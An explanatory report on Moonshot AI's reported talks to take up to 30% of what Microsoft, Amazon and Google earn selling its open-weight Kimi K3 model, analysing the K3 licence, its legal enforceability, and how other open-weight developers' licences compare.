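# Moonshot AI's request for up to 30% of US cloud revenue from Kimi K3

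## What did Moonshot reportedly ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google for?

In August 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what each would earn by selling access to Moonshot's language model Kimi K3 on their cloud platforms. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) made the talks public on 26 August and put the share at up to 30%. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) and run them, subject to its licence.

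Moonshot is based in Beijing. Yang Zhilin, who trained as an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in 2023. Its investors include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba and Tencent, according to China Money Network, and it raised more than $2 billion in May 2026. Moonshot's chat assistant and the models behind it are both called Kimi.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced model in wide release, from the American developer Anthropic. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 a little lower, finding it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, especially on long tasks with many steps. Another model-ranking service, Arena.ai,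 put K3 first at building web interfaces.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Even a large AI chip holds only a few hundred gigabytes, so running one copy of K3 requires a group of linked chips, with additional memory for processing requests. Reuters cited analysts who expected few customers to run the model themselves, so most companies that want K3 will buy access from a provider that hosts it.

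Cloud companies often run the model for customers. In managed hosting, the cloud company copies the weights onto its own machines and sells access to the model. A customer's program sends text to the cloud, which runs the model and returns its reply, a process engineers call inference. The cloud company charges by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word, and its rate is higher for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which it processes. When the weights came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer who submits a 20,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary would pay 6 cents for the input and 1.5 cents for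 the output. The host collects the 7.5 cents, and Moonshot receives only what its contract with the host, if any, provides.

American clouds had carried Kimi models before. The *Moonshot AI* page in AWS's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models, lists two earlier ones, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. The payment arrangement was new in August. Reuters wrote that any deal could be the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI company and a major US cloud.

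### The reported terms

Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from "K3-related services" on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks who were not named because the discussions were private. For every $100 of such revenue, the cloud provider would pay Moonshot at most $30 and cover the cost of running the model from what it kept. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* described this as the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which the platform takes a cut and the developer keeps the rest.

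Nobody has published a definition of "K3-related services". The phrase could mean only the sale of tokens, or it could also include fees for adapting the model to a customer's data, or even the rent on accelerators where customers run their own copy of K3. The size of a 30% share depends heavily on which of these count.

The 30% figure is a maximum. Moonshot has not published it as a price, and it does not come from the licence clause that Willison quoted, which contains no percentage. That clause requires a company selling the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. "Up to" could mean a sliding scale based on volume, an opening demand that Moonshot expected the clouds to bargain down, or different requests to different clouds. Reuters did not report which. Some coverage omitted "up to", including The Next Web's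 headline, though the article itself included it. A sum calculated at 30% is the most a cloud would have paid under the reported request, and the likely payment could be well below that.

Another reason to treat the 30% as only a request is that one of the three sources told Reuters the parties had yet to settle how to split the revenue. Data access and the auditing of token usage were also unresolved. This account of the open issues comes from that source alone.

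Auditing matters because, if a cloud provider runs the model, it also keeps the records of how many tokens customers used and what they paid. The Next Web pointed out that the provider would be calculating the amount it owes. Moonshot would want a way to check the figures, and the providers would have to decide how much of their records to show.

The terms on data access are less clear, since Reuters did not report who wanted access to what. The Next Web took them to concern how much Moonshot could see of customers' prompts and the model's replies, and judged this the provision most likely to decide the outcome. Managed hosting does not require the developer to see either, because a cloud provider can run the model's weights without sending anything back to Beijing. Moonshot would have access only if the contract granted it. The contract might provide usage totals, which would be enough for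 an audit and reveal little about any customer, or more detailed data that Moonshot could use to improve its models. Logs of individual requests would be much harder for an American cloud provider to hand to a Chinese company, and for its business customers to accept.

Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment to Reuters, and Moonshot did not respond. Other articles about the talks add little support, because The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3* is the Reuters text under another headline, and The Next Web took the figure from Reuters. Reuters cited three people with knowledge of the negotiation, which is a respectable basis for a news story, but it did not disclose whether they worked for Moonshot, a cloud provider or an adviser. Each of those would have had its own reasons for wanting a particular number published.

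### Where the figure came from

The 30% figure was circulating before the talks with the three cloud companies became known. On 7 August, Reuters reported on the terms Moonshot was setting out for large commercial users of K3, and on 26 August it described the request to the cloud companies as in line with those terms. This information also came from unnamed sources.

This makes it less likely that Moonshot devised the 30% specifically for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It seems more likely that Moonshot had set the same upper limit for any big company that wants to build a business on K3, then brought it to its largest negotiations. This inference rests on the match between two reports by one news agency, which may share sources. If it is right, Moonshot had less room to give way, because a discount for one of the three would be hard to keep from the other two, and smaller hosts that had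 accepted worse terms would soon ask for the same.

### Agreements that Moonshot had already signed

Moonshot had found partners elsewhere by the time of the August talks. The best documented is Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company listed in Hong Kong. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced K3 and a week before it released the model's weights, Chinasoft filed a voluntary notice with the stock exchange titled *中軟國際與月之暗面簽署Token分成及聯合創新合作協議* (2026), or roughly "Chinasoft International and Moonshot sign a token revenue-sharing and joint innovation agreement".

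Under the agreement, Moonshot and Chinasoft split the income from tokens that customers use on Kimi models in their joint projects, along with any other income from the cooperation. The contract fixes the ratio, but Chinasoft did not disclose it. The deal covers K3, an earlier model called K2.7 Code and later versions of both. The partners planned to set up a joint laboratory and start with the energy and electricity industry, where Moonshot would help adapt its models and Chinasoft would provide industry knowledge and deployment staff. Chinasoft also agreed to give Moonshot's needs priority in the computing centres it was building. Chinasoft's shares rose by as much as 37.5% that afternoon on the news, according to the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞 (*中軟國際飆逾兩成 與月之暗面簽Token分成及合作協議*).

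The agreement is a weaker precedent for Azure or AWS than its title suggests. It does confirm, in a company's own filing, that Moonshot shares token revenue with a business partner. But Chinasoft acts mostly as an integrator, which finds customers, fits the model into their systems and earns a share for doing so. It is unclear from the filing which company collects the customers' money and then pays the other, and the undisclosed split could favour either side. A hyperscale cloud would already have the customers and the machines, and would be paying Moonshot for the right to sell the model.

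DigitalOcean, an American cloud company much smaller than the three in the August talks, is a closer parallel. It has confirmed that it has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, so at least one US host chose to sign a contract. The confirmation does not show how much DigitalOcean pays, or whether it pays a share of revenue rather than, for example, a fixed fee.

The sources for the August report also told Reuters that Moonshot had signed "similar agreements" with some smaller cloud platforms, presumably meaning revenue sharing. They gave no names, percentages or dates, so we can't tell whether DigitalOcean was one of those platforms or how close to 30% any of the agreements came. On the public evidence, some companies had accepted a contract with Moonshot and one had announced a split of token income, but none is known to have agreed to pay 30%.

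A small cloud provider can also gain a good deal from offering a popular model early, and it has little power to negotiate. Its agreement is therefore limited evidence of what Microsoft, a much larger company, would sign.

### What came of the talks

The three sources said the discussions were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. A week later, on 3 September, China Money Network reported that Moonshot was still discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that would let them host the model. The report was about Moonshot's confidential filing for a share listing in Hong Kong.

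As of early December 2026, there was no known public announcement of a signed agreement between Moonshot and any of the three companies, and no known report that the talks had broken down. The Next Web had warned in August that early-stage talks reported by unnamed sources are the deal stories most likely to end quietly, especially when a question of US policy has to be resolved first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. The talks could have failed quietly, or they could be moving slowly, which would be unsurprising with the price, the data and the audit all unsettled. Moonshot could also have signed a private contract. If one of the clouds began to sell K3, customers would see it in the catalogue, but the listing would not reveal what share of the revenue, if any, went to Moonshot.

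On 23 October Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter version of K3 with further training. The model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, and Moonshot promised to release the weights on 4 November. The August report had mentioned only K3. Chinasoft's contract covers later versions of the model, and a cloud provider negotiating in the autumn would have had good reason to insist on the same term, since customers were unlikely to want the July model for long after a stronger one came out. Whether Moonshot and the three clouds ever discussed K3.1 Pro is not publicly known.

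## Why does a cloud need Moonshot's agreement to sell a model anyone can download?

Downloading K3's weights does not give a company an unlimited right to sell access to the model. Moonshot released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License, which lets most people use the model for free but requires large sellers of AI model access to sign a contract with Moonshot first. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all in that group.

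### The terms of the licence

Moonshot AI's licence consists of a grant of permission followed by five numbered clauses. The grant gives anyone who obtains a copy of the model free permission to use it, change it, pass it on, sell copies, fine-tune it (train it further on other data) and build new models from it. It also covers the accompanying code and documentation. Much of the wording comes from the permissive MIT licence, which programmers have long used to share software. The first clause adds only that users must keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

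The restriction on clouds depends on the term "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as giving a third party access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning, for instance through an API (an interface for requests from other programs), so that the third party has "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A cloud customer who writes prompts and chooses the model's settings has that control.

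The definition excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside particular features or a "harness", the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. It also excludes services that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or any affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. It must sign before using K3, or anything derived from it, for "any commercial purpose".

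The $20 million includes all of the group's revenue, whether or not it comes from K3 or AI, so a cloud can't stay under the limit by selling only a little K3 or by moving it into a small subsidiary. The Model as a Service business doesn't have to involve K3 either. On a literal reading, a company that sells access to other models would have to sign an agreement to put K3 inside an email program, even though the email program alone would fall outside the definition.

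The rest of the licence specifies no price or percentage either. It sets no deadline for Moonshot to answer a request and does not require Moonshot to agree. Moonshot could ask for a fixed fee, computing capacity or nothing at all. The reported request for up to 30% is therefore a negotiating position. Moonshot has leverage because a large host has no commercial rights under the licence until it signs an agreement with Moonshot.

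Another clause requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show "Kimi K3" prominently in its interface. The $20 million here is one product's revenue in a single month, equivalent to $240 million a year, so many companies that have to sign an agreement would be well below the threshold for displaying the name.

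Two exemptions apply to both duties. The first covers internal use, if no third party gets the software, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. The second covers anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or through a "certified inference partner", a host that Moonshot has approved. The licence does not specify how a host becomes certified, but certification would help a host win business because its customers would have neither duty. Together AI, an American host that works with Moonshot, advertises in its *Model Library* that customers who fine-tune Kimi models may remove the attribution.

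The final clause disclaims all warranties, including any warranty that K3 does not infringe someone else's rights. A cloud provider that wanted a warranty from Moonshot would have to negotiate one in the separate agreement.

Moonshot may also use these agreements to add restrictions. Databricks, an American data and AI company that offers Kimi models as part of its own service, forbids customers from using the models or their outputs to build a competing product. The public K3 licence contains no such ban. Databricks may have added the ban itself, but Moonshot probably asked for it, because it protects Moonshot.

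### What changed after Kimi K2

Moonshot's terms were much less restrictive a year earlier. The K2 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the MIT text plus a requirement that products above the same user and revenue thresholds display "Kimi K2". Under that licence, hosts of any size could download the model and sell tokens without contacting Moonshot. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, confirmed on the day of K3's release that requiring hosts to make a deal was new.

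Some companies' pages still use old labels for K3's license. NVIDIA, which lets developers try the model on its servers, lists a "Modified MIT License", and Together AI's catalogue refers to "the MIT license". Willison noticed that Moonshot had dropped the "modified MIT" name. A developer who relied on the old label would expect at most a display rule and could miss the duty to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

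The terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model that Moonshot unveiled in October, are less clear. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. The download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separately named licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro", but the name does not show whether Moonshot kept the $20 million test or the duty to sign. Moonshot had good reason to keep both, since few clouds would pay for K3 if they could sell its successor without paying Moonshot.

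### Five users of K3

A hospital that runs K3 on its own computers to summarise records for its staff needs no agreement and does not have to display the model's name, because this is internal use. If it begins sending patients letters drafted by K3, the internal-use exemption no longer applies, because outputs reach third parties. The hospital still doesn't need an agreement, because the patients have no control over the model and the hospital is not running a Model as a Service business. The display rule could apply if K3 formed part of a patient service earning more than $20 million a month.

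The hospital could also run its copy on accelerators rented from AWS. AWS would then be supplying machines, and the hospital would be using K3. The licence probably does not require AWS to sign an agreement with Moonshot in that case, though it doesn't address rented hardware directly. That would be less certain if AWS supplied the weights ready to run.

A start-up that hosts models for other companies is running a Model as a Service business, but if its annual revenue is $5 million, it is under the $20 million limit and can sell K3 without Moonshot's agreement. The exception is a start-up that belongs to a larger group whose combined revenue exceeds the limit. The licence does not define "affiliate", so it may be unclear whether the revenue of an investor with a large stake counts too.

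With average revenue of about $1.7 million a month, the start-up would pass the $20 million limit within a year, and it would need a signed agreement by then to keep selling K3. If every request cost 7.5 cents, like the document summary priced earlier, $20 million would be about 267 million requests a year, or 730,000 a day. That is a lot for a young company but not for an established host. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and judged that almost every cloud platform reselling models had already passed it.

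By contrast, the maker of a coding assistant built on K3 can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year without an agreement, because its users get help with code inside a finished program, which fits the exclusion for end-user products. It must display the name once the product earns more than $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users. If the company also sells developers direct access to the model through an API, that is Model as a Service, and with group revenue above $20 million it would need Moonshot's agreement for all its commercial uses of K3, including the assistant. Some coding tools are harder to classify because they let users choose the model and type almost anything into it. Moonshot and the toolmaker could reasonably disagree about whether such a user has "meaningful control".

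OpenRouter is the clearest example of relaying. A marketplace that only passes requests to other companies falls outside the definition, whatever its size, and it has little need for a licence if it never copies the weights. The companies that run K3 to answer those requests have to meet the terms themselves.

Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI would need an agreement to run K3 on its own machines and sell access by the token, even if it offered K3 only to small customers. Each belongs to a group that sells access to models and has revenue far above $20 million, and neither exclusion applies. A cloud might avoid signing by listing K3 in its catalogue while another company runs it, as Fireworks does for some models on Microsoft Foundry. But the exclusion covers only "mere relaying", and a cloud that also supplied the machines or set the price would be doing more than relaying.

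### Could Moonshot enforce the licence?

Open licences usually rely on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. But if nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, a cloud can copy them without permission, and Moonshot's conditions become much harder to enforce.

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that American courts would probably not recognise a copyright in a model's weights. They point out that US copyright requires a human author. A developer's staff choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional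 because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

Moonshot could point out that US courts protect ordinary software's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't easily read it. A cloud would also copy K3's weights in full, whereas many companies that defeated software copyright claims had copied only a functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. Their distinction is persuasive, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent in August 2026. It also considered protection unlikely, but it cited Henderson and Lemley for this, so it adds little independent support.

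*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) instead treats training as a way of compressing data, which would make the weights a copy of the training material or a work derived from it. It also suggests that a *sui generis* right, a special right separate from copyright, could protect the developer's investment. European law has such a right for databases, but US law does not. The compression theory could also hurt Moonshot. If K3 contains copies of other people's work, those people may have claims against Moonshot and any cloud that hosts the model. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to avoid the argument for this reason.

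Moonshot has a better copyright claim to the code it released with K3 than to the weights, but a cloud may not need that code. K3's download page gives instructions for running the model with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs.

If a court did find copyright in the weights, the licence's wording would help Moonshot. US law distinguishes a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from a covenant, which is a promise the owner can enforce only under contract law. Moonshot grants permission "subject to the following conditions", and one of these is a signed agreement before commercial use. A large host that skipped this step could face claims for both copyright infringement and breach of contract.

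#### Enforcing the licence as a contract

Without copyright, Moonshot would have to show that the cloud had accepted a contract. This is fairly easy to show in the United States, where courts often bind people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them and then used the service. Meta goes further and makes people click to accept its terms before they download its Llama models from the official source. But Henderson and Lemley note that other people often re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of these copies may not have agreed to any terms.

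After negotiating with Moonshot over K3, Microsoft, Amazon or Google would find it hard to deny knowing about the licence. Knowing about the terms isn't the same as accepting them, but a court could infer acceptance if the company then downloaded and sold the model.

A valid contract might still be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, and courts sometimes reject those that would recreate a copyright federal law does not grant. In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court held that it was trying to control copying through a contract. Many courts instead follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the Seventh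 Circuit reasoned that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only those who agree to it.

Henderson and Lemley group the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, with the Second. The Ninth Circuit matters most because it covers Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, and California, where Google is. Moonshot might therefore have to sue where the law is least clear.

Henderson and Lemley add that a promise to pay makes preemption less likely, even in the stricter courts. The K3 licence does not quite contain such a promise. It requires a large host to make another agreement but sets no price, and US courts are often reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree. Even if Moonshot won, the court would have to work out what the host owed, and could use Moonshot's contracts with smaller hosts as evidence of a normal price.

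A signed agreement would be much easier to enforce than the licence, whose legal force is uncertain. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against a company that had collected and sold public posts. The judge objected to X using standard terms to control material it did not own, but made clear that the case did not concern a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. An agreement between Moonshot and Microsoft would be such a contract, and a court would probably uphold it. Moonshot therefore has a reason to want signed agreements even if they give it well below 30% of revenue.

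#### The risk of selling K3 without an agreement

Developers have rarely tried to enforce their model terms. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Meta sent takedown notices against unofficial copies of an early Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Terms would be easier to enforce against a large cloud, because it would advertise K3 in a public catalogue and keep records of what it earned.

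A cloud that sold K3 without Moonshot's agreement would risk more than the unpaid revenue share. A court could order it to withdraw K3 after customers had built products on the model, and some would expect compensation. Moonshot could refuse to cooperate on later models. The cloud would also have to argue that a developer's licence did not bind it, which is awkward for companies that license software and models themselves. Google, for example, has attached terms of use to its open-weight Gemma models, and a victory over Moonshot could make those terms harder to enforce.

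But selling K3 without an agreement would save the cloud up to 30% of its K3 revenue and avoid a direct contract with a Chinese company that US officials might later restrict. A small host might take the legal risk. For a large listed company, the saving on one model looks too small to justify becoming the test case, so it would more likely sign or leave K3 out of its catalogue, even if Moonshot would eventually lose in court.

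### Is K3 an open model?

K3 is not open source in the usual sense, because its licence has special terms for one line of business. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, does not allow a licence to discriminate between fields of activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "open-weight" is usually more accurate than "open source", because most developers who release weights keep their training code and data private.

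Moonshot mostly follows this usage. Willison credited it with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source. Its marketing is a little looser. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls that model "open-weight" but is subtitled "Advancing Open Intelligence".

On the discussion page for Moonshot AI's K3 release, one user argued that K3 was a "licensable model" rather than an "open-weight" one, because any sizeable host needs permission to serve it. Another replied that the model was free for personal use and that Moonshot was entitled to protect an expensive product from very large companies. The first user answered that the free terms meant little to small companies, because the hardware alone would cost around $1 million, and that the need for permission would limit price competition between hosts.

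The critic's point about competition has some support, since most of the hosts Willison found on OpenRouter charged exactly what Moonshot did, although they may have copied its price. But the licence allows internal use by companies of any size, and a business with no Model as a Service operation can build products on K3 without signing anything, so the critic was wrong to claim that no company could use K3 without permission.

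The disagreement is partly about which licences count as open. ScanCode LicenseDB classes even the K2 licence as "Permissive". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of 500 leading models, but excluded modified MIT licences from that count as partly restrictive. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundaries between open-source, open-weight and "source-available" AI as unsettled. Source-available is an older software term for code that people can read and often use, within limits set by its owner. Databricks goes furthest and calls the Kimi models "proprietary" in its terms of use.

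K3 is still open-weight in the sense that anyone can download the parameters and run them. But a company can't rely on that label to know what it may sell, since the K2 licence let a cloud of any size offer the model without Moonshot's agreement and the K3 licence does not.

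## Do other open-weight developers charge companies that sell their models?

Most open-weight developers do not charge companies that sell their models. A large cloud can sell OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 or Mistral's main open models without permission or payment. Alibaba comes closest to Moonshot. Since August 2026 it has required big hosts to get a separate licence before they sell its best open model, Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, requires the very largest hosts to pass a security review but mentions no fee.

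### What a large cloud must do before selling each model

IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) compares many of the licences now in use. For a company the size of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, the requirements range from keeping a copyright notice to getting the developer's consent.

| Model | Released | What triggers an extra duty | What the cloud must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral (Mistral) | May 2024 | Any commercial supply | Get a licence from Mistral |
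| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | Over 100 million monthly users in the month before release | Get a licence from MiniMax |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | None | Keep the licence notice |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Over 700 million monthly users in the month before release | Request a licence from Meta |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | None | Keep the licence notice |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Over 100 million monthly users or $30 million in annual recurring revenue | Display the model's name |
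| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | None | Keep the licence notice |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | None | Keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Selling model access, with group revenue over $20 million in 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | Selling model access or a work assistant, with revenue over $50 million in 12 months | Get a licence from Alibaba |
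| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Selling model access, with group revenue over $10 billion in 12 months | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 2026 | Selling model access or a work assistant, at any revenue | Get a licence from Alibaba |

Older licences mostly based their restrictions on the number of users. Llama 4's licence required a company to get Meta's permission if its products together had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the model came out. A start-up that passed that number later would not need permission. Very few companies were that big, and the limit applied whether or not they hosted models for others. The licence set no fee, although some clouds did pay Meta for Llama. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, set the same kind of limit for MiniMax-Text-01, at 100 million users, and could refuse a licence "in its sole discretion". For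 M2, later that year, it required only that large users display the model's name.

Many Chinese developers gave up custom licences during 2025 and adopted the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences instead. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traces this shift to DeepSeek, which had its own licence for its V3 model but released R1 under MIT. DeepSeek seems to have kept using MIT. TMTPost's *当开源大模型开始谈分成* (roughly "When open-source models start talking about revenue shares") lists DeepSeek V4 as MIT-licensed, though TMTPost labels the article as AI-generated.

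Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API when OpenAI released gpt-oss, but GeekWire noted that the model's Apache 2.0 licence put it outside that arrangement, so any cloud could offer it. Amazon also has an open-weight model, Ergo. Its licence matters to Microsoft and Google but hardly to Amazon, which can put its own model on Bedrock without anyone's permission.

The French developer Mistral has long restricted the sale of some of its models but not others. It released the Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Its Non-Production License, introduced with the coding model Codestral, bans all commercial supply of the model without a further licence. This is stricter than Moonshot's rule because it applies to hosts of any size.

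Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under what SemiAnalysis records as a plain MIT licence, and added the security review two months later for GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai alone decides what the review covers and how it works. The revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, so the clause is aimed at companies like the three in the August talks and exempts almost everyone else. Z.ai could use the review to delay or reject a cloud provider, but the licence gives it no stated claim to the provider's revenue. Security is also a plausible motive for the review, because GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

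### Alibaba's terms for Qwen

TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model. The article appeared on 7 August 2026, the same day that Reuters reported Moonshot's terms for large users. Negotiations were continuing, and Alibaba had not settled the percentage. TechNode credited the Chinese site IT Home and named no source inside Alibaba.

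Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max about a week later. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the licence as similar to MIT with two additions. The first is a rule on displaying the model's name, with the same thresholds as K3's. The second requires companies with over $50 million in annual revenue to get a separate licence if they offer model access or coding assistants based on the model.

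Accounts of Alibaba's licence differ on which revenue counts towards the $50 million threshold. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* seems to count only revenue from the service built on the model, while eWeek's August 2026 report on the release counts the aggregate revenue of the business. If eWeek is right, Azure would need a licence from its first Qwen sale, rather than only once its Qwen sales reached that amount. eWeek's version is more likely to be right, because it matches the wording of the K3 licence, which Alibaba's otherwise closely resembles.

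Neither account includes a percentage, and no figure for Alibaba's share has become public since. The published licence is consistent with the reported plan, but like K3's, it only requires large sellers to negotiate.

Alibaba went further with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requiring any company that sells access to the model to get a separate licence, whatever its revenue. A two-person start-up would need Alibaba's permission, although it could sell access to K3 without a separate licence until its revenue passed $20 million. The rule on displaying the model's name has the same thresholds as K3's, and internal use is free under both licences. These terms come from the text of the Qwen Community License 1.0, which a user pasted on the page where Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the weights, when asking why the model was not under Apache 2.0.

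The text also defines an "AI Work Assistant" as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. This category is the biggest difference from Moonshot's terms. It excludes translation tools, shopping assistants and assistants built into products with another main purpose. A company can build a coding assistant on K3 without Moonshot's agreement, but it needs a licence from Alibaba to build one on Flash-Next. The definition's two examples, Qoder and QwenWork, are Alibaba's own products, so Alibaba would be deciding whether to license a competitor.

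#### Why Alibaba's position differs from Moonshot's

According to TechNode, customers pay to use Qwen models on Alibaba's large cloud, but those who run most of the open models in their own data centres generally pay nothing. Under the planned revenue share, Alibaba would also earn money from models run on machines it does not own.

Alibaba charges overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). At those prices, a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would come to $3.20. If Alibaba sold them directly, it would collect the full amount and pay for the computing. If AWS sold them at the same price and owed Alibaba, say, 20%, Alibaba would get 64 cents and have no computing to pay for. Alibaba might be happy with either, but a sale by AWS also helps a rival cloud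 keep a customer who may later buy storage, databases and other services.

Alibaba therefore has a reason to refuse a licence or charge a high price for it. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business to protect, so it could benefit from every customer that AWS finds for K3. Cloud companies also have reason to be warier of Alibaba than of Moonshot, because a revenue share would mean telling a direct competitor how much they were selling.

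Alibaba has also kept some features for itself. Qwen's page for the downloadable version lists it as text-only, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and has built-in tools. The hosted version also takes up to a million tokens at once by default, compared with 262,144 for the downloadable version unless the host extends it. A cloud company that paid to license the public weights would still be selling a weaker product than Alibaba's, unless it also negotiated for the missing features.

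### How a developer of free weights gets paid

A host that downloads a model's weights pays only for the machines that run them, while the developer has already paid to train the model. Suppose that running the model costs $4 per million tokens and both companies charge $5. Each makes a dollar, but the developer has to recover the cost of training out of its dollar. If it raises its price to $6, its customers can go to the host. Under an MIT licence, the developer earns nothing from the host's sales, which may grow as the model becomes more popular.

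*China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs thought Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms to host their open-weight models. Dina called this arrangement "paid weights". The article appeared on 28 July, a day after Moonshot released K3 on such terms.

A developer can instead rely on its own API, but it then competes with every host that has copied its model. Customers may also prefer another host for reasons other than price. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that downloadable weights let them choose a provider that keeps none of their data, which particularly disadvantages a Chinese developer selling to American companies. TechNode reported on 6 August that DeepSeek planned significant increases in its API prices. Because its weights are MIT-licensed, DeepSeek can sustain higher prices only if other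 hosts can't run the models as cheaply or choose not to undercut it.

Keeping the best model closed avoids that competition. Alibaba kept its Max models closed from January 2025 until Qwen3.8, and released the weights of only smaller ones. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* found that during that time, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers took turns leading in open weights. Meta now combines the two approaches. In October 2026 it began selling a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later gave away the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, doubted that this would bring in much revenue, because Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force and its free model would be good enough for many of the same buyers.

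Releasing the API before the weights gives the developer a short monopoly on selling the model. Alibaba (2026) opened its API for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week, and Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after its API. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. A brief head start can't pay for much training. With a longer one, the developer would lose many of the users it hoped to attract, because models become outdated quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September, so holding the weights back for four months would roughly double the gap.

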